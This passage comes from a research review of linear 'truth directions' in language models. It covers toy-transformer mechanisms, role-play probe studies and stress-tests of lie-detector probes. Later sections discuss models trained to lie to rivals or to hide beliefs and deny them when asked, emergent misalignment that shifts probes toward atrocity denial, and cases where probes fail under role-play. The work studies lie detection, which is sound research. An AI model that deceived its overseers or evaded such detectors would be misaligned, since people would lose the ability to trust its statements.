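Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a simple transformer with one attention layer to find out how it infers T. At each position, the layer takes an equally weighted average over the tokens so far. Each token has one coordinate that marks it as an input and another that scores it as a prediction. The model learns only a matrix W, which determines what each token contributes to the average.

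They trained this model with 20 subjects and inspected W. Leaving out the terms for position, a subject x and an attribute y contribute

W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x)),
W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y),

where e marks a token as an input, u marks it as a prediction, g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs, and the four coefficients are positive. "France" therefore adds a prediction of Paris and subtracts itself. "Paris" does the opposite, adding France and subtracting the prediction of Paris.

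If all four coefficients equal 1, the contributions of "France Paris" cancel completely. Those of "France Lima" don't:

−e(France) + u(Paris) + e(Peru) − u(Lima).

This vector has a squared length of 4. The activation at y consists of the token's own mark, a mark for its position and half the summed contributions. Its squared length is therefore 2 after "France Paris" and 2 + 4/4 = 3 after "France Lima".

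Normalisation then divides each activation by its length. Before this step, the position coordinate is 1 in both cases. Afterwards it is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for the true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for the false one, so a threshold of 0.65 separates them. The position coordinate now works as a truth direction, although it originally had nothing to do with truth.

No linear probe could find the truth in this model without normalisation. Before that step, the activation is a sum of one part that depends on x and another that depends on y, so any linear score s(x, y) must satisfy

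s(France, Paris) + s(Japan, Tokyo) = s(France, Tokyo) + s(Japan, Paris).

If both true pairs scored above a threshold and both false pairs below it, the left side would be larger than the right. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise found that, in a small transformer with all its weights trainable, probes did no better than guessing before normalisation and succeeded only after it.

The difference in length also affects the next prediction. When the model reaches "Japan", normalisation divides the score for "Tokyo" by the length of the activation. The activation is shorter if the first pair was true, so "Tokyo" gets a higher score and the model is more confident. After "France Lima", the score is lower, and "Tokyo" ties with "Paris", which is left over from the first pair. Ideally, the model would treat all attributes as equally likely after a false pair. The circuit makes the prediction flatter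 but not uniform.

### Memorisation first, truth later

The circuit can't detect a mismatch unless the model has stored which attribute belongs to the subject, so we would expect memorisation to come first. Ravfogel and colleagues observed this order when they trained a one-layer transformer with learned embeddings and attention on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ at 0.99.

The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. At that point it gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 whether the first pair was true or false, so it was confidently wrong on the false sequences. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the model had seen roughly a million sequences, only about 10,000 of them false. The probability of the correct attribute on false sequences fell at about the same time, which suggests that the model began to use the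 signal as soon as it appeared.

Raising ρ delayed the signal, as we would expect if the reduction in loss drives it. The signal still appeared at ρ = 0.999, where knowing T reduces the loss by only about 0.01 bits per sequence.

At ρ = 1, training contains no false sequences, so knowing T can't improve prediction. The simple model still developed the circuit and could separate false sequences from true ones, but the fully trained model did not. The difference seems to come from attention. The simple model has to average over x and y when it predicts y′, which adds irrelevant predictions about the first subject. Learning to cancel them makes its predictions on true sequences more accurate, and it also lets the model detect a false pair, because a false pair doesn't cancel. The fully trained model can learn to attend only to x′, which loses the information about the first pair.

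Ravfogel and colleagues support this explanation with a calculation showing that true sequences push attention towards x′, but they add that it does not explain why the signal still appears when ρ is below 1 and the model can learn its attention. The two results at ρ = 1 show that a truth direction can arise as a by-product of storing facts, depending on the architecture. Real language models learn their attention, so the fully trained case is the better guide to them. In that case, the direction appeared only when it helped to predict falsehoods.

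The same pattern appeared in ordinary sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues trained transformers with two to nine layers on CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as the language a person speaks. They joined statements in pairs that were either both true or both false, with ρ again at 0.99. The models first memorised the facts. Later, true and false statements became almost perfectly linearly separable in the models, and their predictions became less certain on false sequences. However, each model was trained on only one kind of fact, so these experiments don't explain why a truth direction can transfer between very different subjects.

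### Evidence from larger models

In larger models the two phases overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues tested training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, which EleutherAI trained on web text. They put either true or false statements before a final factual statement. They then measured how often the model completed the final statement correctly, how accurately a probe classified the context as true or false, and how much more uncertain the model was after a false context.

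| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty (entropy) after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

All three rise together from step 3,000 onwards. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases blur because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. This is reasonable, but it leaves the Pythia results as only weak evidence for two phases, since many abilities improve together during training. They also did not find that normalisation created the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. They present their circuit as one way a truth direction can arise, not as the mechanism in real models.

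Real training may also be less orderly than either account suggests. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many checkpoints of the OLMo3 models. They gave each checkpoint correctly labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked it to label a common misconception or a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned to label claims by whether they sound true, rather than whether they are true, would do badly. Performance repeatedly rose and fell during training, although the same models were stable on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers measured answers rather than activations, so the truth direction may have been steadier than the models' use of it.

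The clearest test of truth co-occurrence in a large model used Meta's Llama-3-8B and CounterFact statements about which languages people speak. Ravfogel and colleagues asked the model to complete a statement after two true statements or two false ones. Compared with the true statements, the false ones raised the loss on the correct answer by 1.52 nats, cutting its probability by a factor of about 4.5.

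We would expect this from a model that infers T. But both the context and the question concerned languages, so the model might have learned from the prompt only that this particular text assigns people the wrong language. An experimenter could check by putting false statements about chemistry before a question about languages. If the probability of the correct language still fell, the model would have to be using something more general than a pattern in the answers.

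They also steered the model by adding three times the difference-of-means vector at every position in layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements, so the direction influences how the model responds to a false context. But because the steering also changed the activations of the earlier statements, it might have made those statements look true, made their author look reliable, or simply made correct languages more likely. Whichever is right, the model appears to use the signal to predict falsehoods as well as truths, which is relevant to whether it favors truth over falsehood.

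### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

The reduction in loss occurs only if the truth of one statement helps predict the truth of the next. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence of this in MAVEN-FACT, a dataset in which annotators labelled the events mentioned in documents. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same document would both have this label about 0.04% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, and they concluded that false assertions tend to appear in the same articles.

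In *MAVEN-Fact*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) give the negative label to events that certainly did not or will not happen, and they told annotators to judge only by the text. The label therefore doesn't mean that the sentence is false. One of their examples describes a driver who braked but was unable to stop in time. The event "stop" gets the negative label because the driver didn't stop, but the sentence may be true.

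The labelling scheme comes from an older dataset, FactBank. In *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, Saurí (2008) tells annotators to set aside what they know about the world and to treat all sources as equally reliable. Saurí gives the disclosure in "The size of the contingent was not disclosed" as one example of an event that did not take place. Under these rules, if an article stated that NASA filmed the moon landing in a studio, annotators would label the filming as a fact.

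The dataset's documents also make it a poor place to look for falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but they come from Wikipedia, according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the collection. Wikipedia contains errors, but its editors try to remove them, so few of its pages contain one false claim after another.

Some of the clustering may come from the annotation rules. Under one of Li and colleagues' rules, if an event certainly did not happen, any event marked as its precondition gets the same label. This would produce pairs of negative labels within a document whatever its author was like.

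The MAVEN-FACT figures therefore show that some articles report more things that didn't happen than others do, which is not evidence that false statements cluster. Truth co-occurrence is still plausible, because authors clearly differ in accuracy, and Llama responds to false context as we would expect of a model trained on text with this property. Direct evidence would require a corpus in which fact-checkers had checked many claims from each page.

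### What "true" means in the artificial text

Ravfogel and colleagues define truth as the most frequent attribute, which is easier with their random falsehoods than it would be in real text. Random falsehoods are spread across many wrong attributes, so the correct one can be the most frequent even when most sequences are false. With 512 attributes and 90% of sequences false, the correct attribute would still follow its subject about 10% of the time, and any particular wrong one only 0.2% of the time.

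Real falsehoods often agree with each other, as when many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that uniform errors are a simplification. Suppose we change their setup so that every false sequence gives the same wrong attribute for a given subject. A model that ignores T must divide its probability between two answers, with an average loss of H₂(ρ), while a model that uses T has no loss. The saving is again H₂(ρ), so distinguishing the truth from a consistent myth reduces loss as much as distinguishing it from random errors. But if ρ is 0.5, the truth and the myth are equally frequent, and nothing in the data indicates which is which. If ρ is below 0.5, the myth would count as "true" under this definition.

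*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models favour correct answers in such cases. The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. After training, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. If a model only reproduced the frequencies in its training text, the two probabilities would be equal.

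When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%, and the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When all the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule, no model preferred the correct solution, and the largest gave it 49%. One exception was a narrower false rule that changed only the first multiplication, where the correct solution got 56%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Still, most of the results suggest that training filters out unpredictable errors but has little tendency to filter out a consistent falsehood that appears as often as the truth.

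Krestnikov measured what the models would write and did not test whether they had a truth direction. A model with no preference between two answers could still represent which is correct, but it is hard to see what that representation could be based on when the artificial text covers only single subjects and their attributes. Such text leaves out the connections between true claims, such as those between a country's capital and its embassy addresses, and these connections might allow a model to favour a rare truth over a common myth.

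The circuit also comes close to encoding likelihood. It compares the attribute that the model predicted for x with the one that appeared, and in this text the predicted attribute is the most probable one. An activation that recorded only how surprising y was would separate the same sequences. Negation would distinguish that activation from the circuit's comparison, but the artificial text contains none. After "Paris is not in France", the circuit would still detect a match between Paris and France, so it is a better model of Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction than of their general truth direction.

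Finally, the hidden bit T describes the whole sequence, so it also measures source reliability. When the model reaches x′, the second attribute hasn't appeared yet, and the probe detects whether the sequence is the kind that gives correct attributes. Because y and y′ are always drawn from the same source, the truth of the first statement and the reliability of the source almost always match.

A truth direction and a source reliability direction could rank claims differently in a longer passage. Suppose an encyclopaedia article makes nine true claims and then a false one, while a pamphlet makes nine false claims and then a true one. If the simple circuit averaged over all the tokens so far, each mismatch would add to the length of the activation. By the end, the article would have one mismatch and the pamphlet nine, so the circuit would rank the article's false claim above the pamphlet's true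 one, as a source reliability direction would.

A deeper network could represent a statement's truth separately from its author's reliability. In four of five runs with three layers, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the model first detected the mismatch at y and then copied the result to x′. In a longer passage, such a network could record at the end of each statement whether it was true, and combine these records elsewhere to estimate the author's reliability. Ravfogel and colleagues did not train a model on passages that mix true and false statements, so we don't know whether it would learn to do this, though the bootstrapping objection gives some reason to expect it.

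## What the direction does when a model plays a character with false beliefs

Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial text has no authors who are sincerely and consistently wrong, but role-play can supply them. If a user asks a language model to play Charles Darwin in 1882, the character should assert that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, because physicists of his time believed in this invisible medium. Physicists have since abandoned the idea, so the character's belief conflicts with the facts, even though neither the sentence nor the model has changed.

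Role-play is therefore the clearest test of whether a truth direction follows the beliefs of the character or, in the persona selection model's terms, of the author behind it. If it follows the character's beliefs, it should group the sentence about the aether with truths when the model plays Darwin. Role-play can't distinguish the truth hypothesis from the truthful persona hypothesis, because they make the same prediction here, as they do for other misconceptions.

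### Fifteen historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude wrote 120 falsehoods that people of the era believed and 120 on similar topics that they would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a probe that tracks only truth should score them alike.

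The researchers got models to play the characters by using a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation), by supplying up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or by fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. The fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B spoke as the character in 98% of its replies to questions about its identity, so if the truth direction didn't move, the cause wasn't a failure to adopt the role.

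They trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements, retrained them for each fine-tuned model, and put the scores on a common scale:

z = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements).

An average falsehood has a z of 0 and an average truth a z of 1. If the model came to represent the character's false beliefs as ordinary truths, their z would rise to about 1.

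After fine-tuning, the scores of the era's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues don't say which layer this figure comes from, but they say they used the same convention as for their other fine-tuned models, which for Llama would mean layer 56 of 80. The false beliefs ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the era accepted, so they were probably at about 0.38 before fine-tuning. The era's beliefs don't explain why they started that high, because falsehoods that the era rejected scored nearly the same before any role-play.

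The probe scored the two sets alike, even though many nineteenth-century authors wrote about the aether as a fact and hardly anyone ever asserted the falsehoods in the other set. This is mild evidence that the direction does not measure plausibility, in the sense of how often text asserts a claim. The evidence is only mild because modern authors probably wrote far more of the training text, and they mention the aether mostly as a mistake.

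The model's behaviour was consistent with the probe's results. The researchers put a claim into the model's turn and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Llama defended the era's false beliefs 14% of the time, its true beliefs 65% and the rejected falsehoods 0.5%. The model often backed down while still speaking as the character.

The character's beliefs had a small effect on the probe. Role-play lowered the raw scores of all kinds of statement, but it lowered the era's false beliefs least. At layer 56, the gap between those beliefs and other falsehoods widened by 0.86 under a system prompt and by 0.93 after fine-tuning. These figures are not comparable with the 0.05, because they are in the probe's raw units (log-odds) and are measured against falsehoods whose own scores were falling. Much of the effect may come from the historical setting rather than the character.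 At layer 30, 32 facts about the right person widened the gap by 0.88 log-odds, but facts about other people in the study also widened it by 0.67, and encyclopaedia-style facts by 0.33.

To find a direction for what the persona would endorse, Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the two kinds of falsehood. It was 95% accurate, and its cosine with the truth direction was −0.003. The cosine between two random directions would typically be about 0.02 away from zero. The researchers do not say which layer these figures come from. They conclude that the truth probe is not just detecting what the persona would say.

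The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly orthogonal probes can still carry much the same information, as Ying and colleagues showed. The two sets of falsehoods also differ in content as well as endorsement. One consists largely of superseded theories and the other includes invented historical events, so a probe could separate them by recognising old theories without representing that Darwin accepts them. The truth probe's own scores are better evidence. Its average raw score was 0.41 for the era's true beliefs, −1.10 for its false beliefs and −0.97 for the falsehoods the era rejected, so endorsement had almost no effect on the score.

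### Emergent misalignment and character training

Some kinds of training change a model more deeply than playing a role does. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful material makes a model broadly harmful. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice, after which 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none. They then scored false statements in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial to simple geography.

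They also tried Open Character Training, a method developed by Maiya and colleagues. It starts from a short written constitution for each character, trains the model to prefer answers that follow it, and then fine-tunes the model on self-descriptions in the character's voice. The table gives the results for Llama. Probe scores run from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and they retrained each probe on the model it scored.

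| Training | What the probe figure measures | Layer | Figure | Falsehoods defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | Rise of the era's false beliefs | Probably 56 | 0.05 | 14% of the era's false beliefs |
| Character training | Rise of the era's false beliefs relative to rejected falsehoods | 30 | 0.124 | 62% of the era's false beliefs |
| Character training | The same | 56 | 0.201 | The same |
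| Emergent misalignment | Rise of falsehoods that deny atrocities or praise their perpetrators | 56 | 0.28 | 56% of falsehoods in all 13 categories |

Character training seems to fall between the other two on the probe, but the figures don't all measure the same thing. Those for character training are relative to a second set of falsehoods, while the other two are plain rises. Layer 30 may also be a poor layer to probe in this model. When Sturgeon and colleagues applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in chat format, it did no better than guessing at layers 24 to 30, though its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56.

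The 56% for emergent misalignment includes control statements, such as the claim that K2 is the tallest mountain, as well as harmful falsehoods. The model defended the control statements at high rates too, although the probe's scores had hardly changed on them. Part of the figure therefore reflects a general tendency to defend claims, but this doesn't explain all of it, because the same model defended true statements only 35% of the time.

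Retraining the probe for each model can also make a model appear to invert the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used 14 differently worded instructions to have Llama-3.1-8B play a game in which it should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He then tested truth probes on the rival trials at the final layer. With a new probe for each wording, the AUROC ranged from 0.08, which looks like inversion, to 1.00. With one fixed probe, it ranged only from 0.875 to 1.00.

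The result for emergent misalignment holds under this check. When Sturgeon and colleagues used the original model's probe and scale at layer 56, the rise for atrocity denial was 0.48 instead of 0.29. The result for character training is less secure because the size of the rise depends heavily on the choice of scale, although it was positive by every measure. With the original probe and scale, the relative rise at layer 56 fell from 0.201 to 0.04, but with the original direction and a scale reset on the trained model's own true and false statements, it was 0.39. This could happen if character training had pushed true and false statements closer together along the original direction, so that a small movement covered much of the remaining distance.

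The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast with role-play, because the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 examples in both cases. After training on Ada Lovelace's answers, scores for her era's false beliefs rose by 0.17 at layer 56. In the matching run on bad medical advice, scores for falsehoods about atrocities rose by 0.44. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning steers the model towards a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment changes its worldview. Alternatively, part of the change may concern values, since praise for Hitler is a moral judgement as much as a factual claim, and Ying and colleagues found that a general truth direction also separates good conduct from bad. But atrocity denial is a matter of fact, and with the retrained probe its scores rose at least as much as those for praise.

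### True and false answers from the same character

Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's turn, so the models had not written them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues used falsehoods that the models wrote themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character whose beliefs contradict the facts, giving 8,916 responses in total.

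The researchers used 15 characters, five each from the real world, fiction and history. They included a flat-earther, a party member from George Orwell's *1984* and a medieval physician. The prompts only described the character, as in "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", and didn't list the facts to deny. The researchers kept a question only if all three models gave the true answer as the assistant and clearly contradicted it as the character.

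When each answer stays under its original prompt, every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a character's, so a probe can get a perfect score by telling the prompts apart, without detecting truth. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers under the character's prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist says in one copy that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government filmed it in Hollywood.

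They tested eight existing probes and one of their own. These are the AUROCs for six of them on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Layer | Original prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth probe | 18 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Truth probe adapted to chat | 20 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest versus dishonest instructions | 22 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
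| "Did you lie?" | 31 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat | 34 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 20 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain truth probe follows the work of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, and its training data includes statements about cities and Spanish words. The third probe was trained on statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. DolusChat is a large collection of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts.

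The "Did you lie?" probe (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reads a model's activations at its reply to that question, which follows each answer. Under the shared prompt its AUROC was 0.33, so it usually ranked the character's falsehood above the truth. It scored 0.99 when von Klinski and colleagues placed the same two answers under the assistant's prompt. A likely explanation is that a model playing a sincere flat-earther will deny having lied when it says that the Earth is flat. The probe seems to follow the character's point of view, at least under prompts like the shared one.

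The same answers could also help test whether the direction encodes source reliability. Two answers with the same prompt have the same apparent source, so reliability predicts the same ranking as truth. As with the crank and the encyclopaedia, the informative comparison would be between a true answer from the flat-earther and a false one from the assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues report the other three combinations of answer and prompt but not this one.

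### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

For the last three columns of the table, the researchers tested whether a probe might be detecting a property other than truth, called a confounder. In each test, they reversed the usual relationship between truth and one confounder.

The likelihood test extends the earlier negation controls to a chat. The prompt contains a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the previous answers are wrong. The model then typically gives the next wrong answer a probability above 99% and the right one about 1%. The plain truth probe still scored 0.98, which is further evidence that it does not measure likelihood. However, the prompt also states the correct answer to each question, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the model's answer matches it.

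The persona-belief test uses characters such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows her reply to agree or disagree with this view, so neither 42 nor 13 breaks an instruction. The plain probe had an AUROC of 0.62, only a little better than guessing. Several other probes scored close to 1 on this test but did badly with the 15 characters, so the mention of a character's belief is not enough to explain their failures.

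In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. For example, the system prompt might require an integer in square brackets, and the question might be 7 + 6. The two answers are "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the rule. In half the cases the rule requires parentheses instead, so a preference for one type of bracket can't produce a high score.

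On Llama, seven of the eight existing probes scored below 0.4 on this test. The exception was a probe that scored almost everything in reverse. The obedient answer is always the false one, so the plain truth probe's score of 0.07 means it ranked the obedient answer above the disobedient one in 93% of pairs. This is surprising because the probe was trained on bare statements about cities and Spanish words, with no instructions to obey.

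Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to be honest, so that dishonesty and disobedience become related in the activations. The plain probe reads the last token of the answer, which here is the offending bracket. That position does not seem to explain the failure, because the score rose only to 0.16 when they moved the reading to the marker that ends the assistant's turn. Likelihood does not seem to be responsible either, given the result of the quiz. The failure fits the earlier suspicion that general truth directions encode whether a sentence is acceptable by the standards that apply to it, of which truth is usually one. The finding does not hold for every model, since the plain probe scored 0.51 on Gemma 4.

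### Training on correct answers that disobey

A probe cannot learn to distinguish truth from compliance if the two always coincide in its training data. Let τ be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let c be 1 for an answer that follows the instructions and −1 for one that doesn't. Suppose that the probe's score is

score = aτ + bc.

When the user asks for a fact, only a true answer complies with the request, so c = τ and the score is (a + b)τ. The probe classifies this data perfectly whenever a + b is positive, so it might measure truth alone (b = 0), compliance alone (a = 0) or a mixture.

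Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on plain and negated statements together with "forced-opposite" questions. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "Yes" as true even though it disobeys the system prompt. For these answers, c = −τ, so the score is (a − b)τ. To classify both the statements and these answers correctly, a must be larger than |b|, so the probe gives truth more weight than compliance.

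The same examples also separate truth from likelihood, because all three models, when given the instruction, assigned the false answer more than 99% of the probability shared between "Yes" and "No". Apart from these examples, the new probe's training data closely resemble the chat-adapted truth probe's. They also include the extra topic of chemical symbols, but a version of the new probe trained without it performed almost as well on Llama.

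Jayabahu calls the complete agreement of two labels in the training data "perfect aliasing". In his game, a truthful report is also the prescribed answer when the listener is an ally, whereas the prescribed answer to a rival is false. A probe trained only on ally trials therefore satisfies

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

on rival trials, because one label is the reverse of the other. In Gemma-2-9B models that he had trained to lie to rivals, such a probe had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 at the final layer. One trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.00. The first result might have suggested that the models had stopped representing the truth, but the second shows that the information was still there. Two features of the experiment limit what it establishes. The prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may only have found a copy of the input, and the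 second probe had about twice as many training examples.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes had a lower AUROC in these untruthful contexts than in truthful ones, but the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

The new probe's perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising because, as von Klinski and colleagues say, they designed its training data so that it would pass them. Its 0.976 under the shared character prompt is more impressive, since its training data contained no characters. The forced-opposite questions only partly explain that score. On Llama, reading the plain truth probe at the end of the assistant's turn instead raised its AUROC from 0.607 to 0.898. Chat formatting added nothing, and the forced-opposite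 questions raised the AUROC further, to about 0.98. The forced-opposite questions seem to have mattered much more on Gemma 4, where the chat-adapted probe scored 0.215 under the shared prompt and the new probe scored 0.988.

The three confounders don't account for every failure either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.17 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain, and the new probe may be vulnerable to some of them. The new probe was weakest on fictional characters, with an AUROC of 0.89 for a wizard from *Harry Potter* on Llama and 0.69 on Gemma 3. One of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal. A model could represent the answer as correct within the story, as it seems to do for Frodo and the One Ring, without treating it as true of the real world.

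### How the two studies fit together

Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play barely changed the truth direction, while von Klinski and colleagues found that many truth and lie probes failed during role-play. Both teams used Llama 3.3 70B and trained truth probes on statements collected by Marks and Tegmark, so their results seem to conflict.

Much of the difference comes from how the two groups read the activations. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the layer for each probe by testing it on data like its training data. For the plain truth probe, this meant bare statements, and they picked layer 18. That test couldn't show whether the probe worked in a chat. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this and found that Llama's plain-text probe was unreliable between layers 24 and 30 but worked at layer 56. At layer 18, von Klinski and colleagues' plain probe was already weak without a character,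 scoring only 0.77 when they placed both answers under the assistant's prompt. The character's prompt lowered this to 0.61.

The studies also measured different things. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far the average score of a set of falsehoods moved. Von Klinski and colleagues measured whether each probe ranked true answers above false ones, which can fail even if the averages hardly move. The position of the statement may matter too. A model playing a flat-earther follows the system prompt when it says that the Earth is flat, but not when the user makes the false statement. If a probe responds to compliance, its score will therefore be affected mainly when the statement is the model's own answer. But position can't be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues obtained similar results when they moved their statements to the assistant's turn.

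The studies suggest that a model's activations still distinguish true statements from false ones during a short role-play, but that a poorly chosen probe can fail to detect the difference. This is evidence against the view that every truth direction just encodes the current character's beliefs. The studies also suggest that the direction researchers find with ordinary true and false statements may combine truth with compliance.

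### Longer conversations

Longer role-play is harder to reconcile with a stable truth direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, which von Klinski and colleagues also used. They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. A direction that had separated correct from incorrect answers then reversed. They suspected that it encoded what counts as correct behaviour, which resembles the compliance confounder, so they fitted a new direction with opposite-day examples in the training data, labelled according to the facts. This is much the same remedy as the forced-opposite questions.

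The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers replayed this conversation to Gemma and asked it yes-or-no questions at different points. For each question, they subtracted the direction's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. The difference became negative for questions about chakras but stayed positive for general science. Gemma's own accuracy on chakras also fell, from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

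In another conversation, Gemma played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious. The direction switched back and forth as Gemma changed sides, which suggests that the reversal depends on the model's current role rather than on a lasting change in what it knows. The effect was much weaker after science-fiction stories clearly presented as stories. It was also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

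These results are the best evidence for the view that a truth direction follows the current speaker, though only on the topics of the conversation. The labels in the argument about consciousness are disputable because the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" isn't obvious, but the chakra questions are less controversial. Several differences might explain why von Klinski and colleagues' probe held up better on the same model, with an average AUROC of 0.90. Their role-play used a one-sentence character prompt and a single question, whereas in the longer conversations the model appears to have already affirmed the false claims. They also read the activations at the end of the turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read them at the word "Yes" or "No". Von Klinski and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work, so it is unclear whether their probe would also reverse in them.

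### Truth and the assistant's beliefs

A probe that ignores the beliefs of every character the model plays might still track the beliefs of the assistant, which is itself a persona. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the assistant consistently asserts when it has no incentive to lie. They asked the assistant each question five times and discarded questions where its answers disagreed with the facts. This filter makes sense for a lie detector, because no probe can recover knowledge the model doesn't have. But the true answer to every remaining question is also the assistant's answer, so these questions can't show whether a probe tracks the truth or the assistant's beliefs.

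Jayabahu's argument about aliasing therefore applies to the test's labels too. The new probe's AUROC of 0.976 for truth is also its AUROC for the assistant's belief on the same data. The forced-opposite questions can't separate the two, because they contrast truth with what the model has been told to say, and the assistant would give the true answer without that instruction. Sturgeon and colleagues labelled their statements by the modern consensus, which an assistant trained on modern text should nearly always share, so their study doesn't separate truth from the assistant's belief either.

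Emergent misalignment comes closest to separating truth from the assistant's beliefs, because it changes the assistant itself. The direction moved part of the way towards Holocaust denials, although the facts had not changed. We would expect this if the direction encoded the assistant's beliefs, but also if the training had damaged the model's underlying knowledge of history. It is also unclear whether the assistant's default beliefs had changed, because only 6% of its open-ended answers were misaligned, and the researchers tested its commitment to denials that they had written for it.

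Researchers could instead look for evidence of belief in a model's written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to act on hidden beliefs and deny them when asked. The reasoning of one model shows that it treats every user as a woman, but it tells users that it has no information about their gender. Its belief is false when the user is a man. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did badly on the 13 models. Their median balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 when the researchers prompted the original models to lie. The detectors may have failed because they track something other than belief, or because they don't transfer to lies that models were trained to tell.

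Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity in these tests. To show that a model is lying, a researcher must first show that it believes the opposite, which already requires a way of detecting lies. Role-play makes this harder, because a prompt may lead the model to sincerely adopt the character's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating the assistant's belief as the standard, but their test therefore cannot show whether a probe detects anything beyond that belief.

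A more direct test would use questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong. A probe that ranked the assistant's wrong answer above the right one would be tracking the assistant's belief, while the opposite ranking would mean it was detecting something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) describes an apparent case of the opposite ranking. A model answered that the singer Sting was a police officer, although a probe on its activations indicated otherwise. But most such disagreements occurred when either the model or the probe was uncertain, so they don't show a clear conflict between truth and a settled belief. A clean test would need a confident error by the assistant and, as with the old chromosome count, evidence for the right answer in the pretraining text.

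## Whether a feature selected for prediction can be about truth

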